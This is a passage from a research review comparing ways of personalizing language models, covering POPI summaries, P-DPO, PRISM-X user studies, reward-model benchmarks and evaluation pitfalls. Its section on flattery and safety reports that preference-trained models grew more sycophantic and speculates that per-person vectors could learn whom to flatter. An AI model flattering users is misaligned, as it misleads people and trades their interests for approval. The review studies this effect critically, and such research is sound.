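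A summary lowers this loss only if it helps predict the person's choice beyond what the prompt already shows. Padding doesn't help, and the average summary for the explanations dataset shrank from 536 tokens to 53, although the loss contains no penalty for length. The gain came from the content rather than the brevity, since the win rate stayed at about 47% when Chen, Liu and colleagues told the untrained model to write equally brief summaries.

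POPI was tested on the three synthetic datasets from FSPO, with four labelled pairs per user for reviews and explanations and eight for Roleplay. None of the test users appeared in the training data. GPT-4o, given the user's true description, compared each method's answers with those of Llama 3.2 3B without further training.

| Method | Explanations | Reviews | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Answering model frozen* | | | |
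| Labelled pairs in the prompt | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Untrained summary | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| POPI summary | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| *Answering model fine-tuned* | | | |
| Labelled pairs in the prompt | 56.1% | 89.5% | 38.7% |
| PAL-A embedding | 51.3% | 78.7% | 28.4% |
| PAL-B embedding | 51.7% | 78.4% | 33.0% |
| LoRe embedding | 51.0% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
| POPI summary | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% |

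LoRe, like PAL, learns a small set of personal weights on components that all users share. POPI beats all three embedding methods on every dataset, though its lead over LoRe on Roleplay is within the margin of error. However, the set-up put embeddings at a disadvantage because each of the 20,000 training examples came from a different user, so each vector was learned from a few labels at most. P-DPO worked best with hundreds or thousands of labels per vector.

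The baselines also look weak. FSPO puts labelled pairs in the prompt too, and Singh and colleagues reported win rates of 81.3% on Roleplay with the DPO loss and 97.8% on explanations, compared with 38.7% and 56.1% in this table. Chen, Liu and colleagues don't appear to have used FSPO's supervised first stage, which may explain much of the gap. The table also has no model trained on impersonal preferences. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, such a model won 72.4% on Roleplay, slightly more than POPI's 70.1%.

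### Moving a summary to another model

Chen, Liu and colleagues gave the same summaries to eight other models without further training. The average win rate was 71% on explanations, 80% on reviews and 53% on Roleplay. Putting the labelled pairs in the prompt instead gave 63%, 63% and 43%. So the summaries transfer to other models, at least for simple tastes such as a preferred level of difficulty.

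Whether a written summary helps depends on the model that reads it. On explanations, the 1-billion-parameter Llama won 27% of comparisons when given the preference pairs and 63% when given the summary. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, won 79% with the pairs and 71% with the summary. A capable model can work out someone's preferences from the pairs, and a summary may leave out details it could have used.

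Summaries also lost information on a fourth dataset, AlignX, which contains forum discussions with demographic details, past posts and labelled pairs. A fine-tuned answering model predicted preferences 2 to 3.5 points more accurately from the raw data than from POPI's summaries on all four test sets.

Text summaries may not transfer between models, either. In an ablation with 1-billion-parameter models, Chen, Liu and colleagues alternated between training the writer and training the answering model. The summaries grew to about 2,000 tokens, and the original answering model had a win rate of only 17% with them, compared with 53% with summaries from the normal procedure. The two models had adapted to each other, much as P-DPO's vectors and adapter do. The normal procedure avoids this by freezing the answering model while training the writer.

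A readable summary reduces privacy if a developer sends it to another company's model, because that company can read it too. Users can remove sensitive details first, which they can't do with a vector.

### An instruction that did not improve with training

Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, tried a way to learn from other people that takes less compute. They kept a 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, frozen and searched for one good instruction for turning any person's history into a written persona. In each round, the model read cases in which the personas had led to wrong predictions and rewrote the instruction. They used 40 people for training, 30 for selecting the best version of the instruction, and 200 others for testing it.

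The study is useful because it includes two control experiments. One used the original handwritten instruction without search. The other ran the search with mismatched histories, so each persona was trained on one person's history and tested on another's. The tasks were to predict which of 15 categories a person would give a news article and how many stars, from one to five, they would give a product.

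| What the frozen model received | News categories, accuracy | Star ratings, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Persona of a random other person | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Persona, original instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| Persona, improved instruction | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| Persona, instruction from mismatched histories | 74.0% | 0.425 |
| 20 relevant items from the person's history | 79.0% | 0.250 |

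Written personas helped only when they described the right person. Searching for a better instruction brought no improvement. The search was scored on 30 selection users, too few to detect the 10-point advantage that the right person's history gave in the final test. Byrne and colleagues conclude that the search had no usable signal, since its score hardly changed when they swapped those users' histories. That conclusion is too strong, because the measured change in accuracy was 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 11.7, which includes a 10-point advantage. POPI's success with 20,000 users also suggests that this kind of learning is possible with more data and a trainable writer.

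The clearest result is that retrieved examples did best on star ratings. A persona might describe Ben as a harsh critic, but his past reviews show which faults make him take off one star and which make him take off three. Neither task involves generating text, so the result may not apply to people's preferences between answers.

### How the ranking of methods depends on the data

Retrieval did far worse in Dong and colleagues' comparison of reward models. They put a person's three most relevant labelled pairs in the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and it predicted that person's choices no better than chance on any dataset. This model is smaller and older than Qwen3, and they suspect it couldn't infer a preference from examples, so using written evidence seems to require a more capable model.

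Their comparison also shows how much the ranking of learned methods depends on the amount of data. All figures are accuracies, and the column headings give the number of training samples.

| Reward model | Personalized Soups, 1,000 | Personalized Soups, 50,000 | TL;DR, 35,000 | Personal-LLM, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everybody | 50% | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| Separate model per person | 74% | 80% | 62% | 86% |
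| P-DPO's embedding and loss | 55% | 86% | 68% | 88% |
| VPL | 57% | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| GPO | 49% | 51% | 59% | 81% |
| Retrieved pairs in the prompt | 50% | 48% | 49% | 51% |

With 1,000 samples from Personalized Soups, separate models beat the shared model with embeddings by 19 points, but with 50,000 samples the shared model was ahead by six. The shared model first has to learn how to use the embeddings, and a small dataset isn't enough for that when users disagree on every pair. On TL;DR, where people mostly agree, the choice of method matters much less.

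Results for people outside the training data need careful reading because "unseen" has two meanings. P-DPO's unseen workers supplied no labels, whereas Cai and colleagues use the word for people who supply a few labels at test time. Dong and colleagues tested people of this second kind on Personal-LLM, without the embedding model.

| Method for a new user | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
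| One model for everybody | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Model of the most similar known user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Shared model, fine-tuned on the new pairs | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Group preference optimization (GPO) uses a small network that learns from many users how to predict further choices from a few labelled examples, much as NP-DPO's encoder does. With 30 pairs, it came within two points of a separate model trained on a user's full data. But it failed completely on Personalized Soups, so one good result for new users doesn't make it a safe choice.

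Borrowing the model of the single most similar user gained almost nothing. *CoPL* (2025) instead combines the embeddings of several known users, without further training, and gives more weight to those whose predicted preferences match the new user's labels.

### PRISM and the people who came back

Most of these comparisons use simulated people. The main public dataset from real people is PRISM, which contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, or about five conversations and 46 ratings per person (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI model to behave. They then wrote their own prompts, some on any subject and others on their values or controversial topics. For each opening prompt, they rated answers from up to four models on a sliding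 scale, then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each later turn.

Individual taste is hard to learn from this data for several reasons. Each person has few conversations, and the two answers at a later turn come from the same model, so they may differ very little. Because people wrote their own prompts, two people rarely judged the same pair of answers, which makes it hard to separate someone's taste from their choice of subject. The researchers also told the models to stay under 50 words, so the answers can't vary much in length, and a preference about length is what P-DPO learned easily from summaries.

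Two years later, 530 of these people returned to test models trained on their own ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared four versions of Llama 3.1:

- P-DPO, with ten vectors per person, built from shared prototypes.
- Ordinary DPO on everybody's pooled ratings.
- The starting model, with no training on PRISM.
- The starting model with a written profile in its prompt.

For the last version, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and one of two kinds of profile. Both kinds listed demographic details, and one also included GPT-4o's summary of the person's stated preferences and past choices. Participants talked to all four versions side by side, without knowing which was which, in four conversations on different themes. One of the researchers, Liu Leqi, had also worked on P-DPO, so the test is not entirely independent.

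| Model | Favourite after the first answer | Rating, compared with the starting model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Ordinary DPO | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Starting model | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Ordinary DPO achieved three quarters of P-DPO's improvement in ratings without any information about the person. The remaining 1.5 points on the 100-point scale were statistically significant, but the difference in final rankings was not, and the difference in first choices was borderline. Those first choices would correspond to P-DPO winning about 53% of direct comparisons with ordinary DPO. Li and colleagues had reported win rates of 60% to 66% on PRISM, using a simulated judge and counting ties as wins.

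The poor results for written profiles don't show that vectors are better than words, because P-DPO had preference training and the profile models did not. Preference training alone was enough to beat the profile models. The experiment did not include a DPO-trained model with the profile in its prompt, the combination that Balepur and colleagues found to work. The profile models also wrote the shortest answers, averaging 262 characters on the first turn, compared with 306 for the starting model and 355 for the two fine-tuned ones. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the profile models' disadvantage in people's choices and rankings was no longer significant.

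Ratings also depended on the kind of profile. Answers based on GPT-4o's summaries averaged 59, about the same as the starting model's, while those based on demographic details averaged 52. Knowing a user's age, gender and job evidently didn't help these models write what that user wanted.

Participants could also reread the statements they had written in 2023. Although 92% agreed that the statement still described their preferences, 47% chose to edit it. Most of the edits were small, but participants could not have edited a vector this way.

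### What each measure misses

Measuring the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs takes little compute and doesn't need a judge, but a model can rank answers well and still write poor ones, as P-DPO did when it produced empty summaries. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' Roleplay test, PAL-A and LoRe had almost the same accuracy, 66.6% and 66.8%, but PAL-A won 28% of comparisons on its generated text and LoRe won 65%. Accuracy and win rate had a correlation of 0.80 across all the methods and datasets in that experiment, so accuracy is a fair guide on average but can be very misleading for a particular model.

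High accuracy can also come from preferences that everyone shares. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) proposes scoring each person's pairs with rewards fitted to that person, to a random other person, and to the whole population. Suppose their accuracies on Ana's pairs are 80%, 65% and 76%. The 15-point gap between the first two shows that her representation is specific to her. But replacing a shared model with a personal one would improve accuracy by only four points, so the population-wide reward is the better baseline for deciding whether personalization is worthwhile.

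A language model that plays a person can judge newly generated text. Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographic details and written statements and having it play that participant. In one condition, it ranked the four models based on transcripts of the participant's real conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations and then ranked the models.

| Source of the ranking | Same favourite as the person | Pairs of models in the same order |
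|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, person's transcripts | 40% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 69% | 79% |

The last column is calculated from the rank correlations that Kirk and colleagues report, ignoring ties. The last row compares two judgments by the same person in the same session, so it shows how consistent people are with themselves.

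Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ones, but these cover only four models, two of which were clearly better than the others. When GPT-4o read the real transcripts, it ranked ordinary DPO above P-DPO, reversing the one comparison that isolates personalization. A judge that agrees with the person on 61% of pairs and makes random errors on the rest would turn a true win rate of 60% into a measured rate of 52%. Errors that favour one style could move the result in either direction. The simulated users were also more sensitive than people to a model's position on the screen.

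This weakens the evidence from simulated judges for P-DPO on PRISM and for PPD on images. FSPO's study avoided the problem by asking real people.

Ratings by the people themselves come closest to measuring what personalization is meant to improve, but they also depend on other things, such as answer length. In PRISM-X, each extra 100 characters in a model's first answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. After an adjustment for length, P-DPO still had a significant lead over the starting model, and ordinary DPO lost more of its lead than P-DPO did. When asked which model seemed personalized, participants named their favourite 79% of the time, so that question doesn't separate personalization from other influences either. All 530 participants had supplied training data, so the study didn't test P-DPO on new users.

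### Flattery, safety and reasoning

Training on people's ratings can also give a model habits that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations for several traits on a ten-point scale. The two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the others on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.63 points higher on behaving like a friend instead of a tool. They also gave more specific answers. Participants gave higher ratings when each of these three traits was stronger, even after adjusting for length. One extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating about two points higher.

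This analysis groups P-DPO with ordinary DPO, so it doesn't show that personal vectors make flattery worse. They could in principle, because a model with a vector for each person can learn whom to flatter and how. The experiment lasted under an hour on average, too short to reveal any harm from months of agreeable answers.

Dong and colleagues tested whether personalization damages a reward model's general abilities, an effect they call a personalization tax. They started with a model that scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. They then fine-tuned it on each preference dataset and tested it on RewardBench again.

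| Fine-tuning data | Safety, one model for everybody | Safety, separate models | Reasoning, one model for everybody | Reasoning, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |
| Personal-LLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| TL;DR | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |

They warn that personalization can reduce safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%. But on every dataset, scores fell more for the model that ignored individual differences than for the separate personal models. The loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on these preferences, with or without personalization, and training one model on contradictory labels may make it worse. Training on Personalized Soups, where users always disagree, lowered scores the most, while training on TL;DR lowered them very little.

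These scores are for reward models, so they don't measure how often a personalized policy would write something unsafe. A developer can run the same check on a policy by comparing it with both the starting model and an ordinary DPO model trained on the same pairs. Without the second comparison, the developer could blame personalization for a drop in safety that ordinary preference training also causes.
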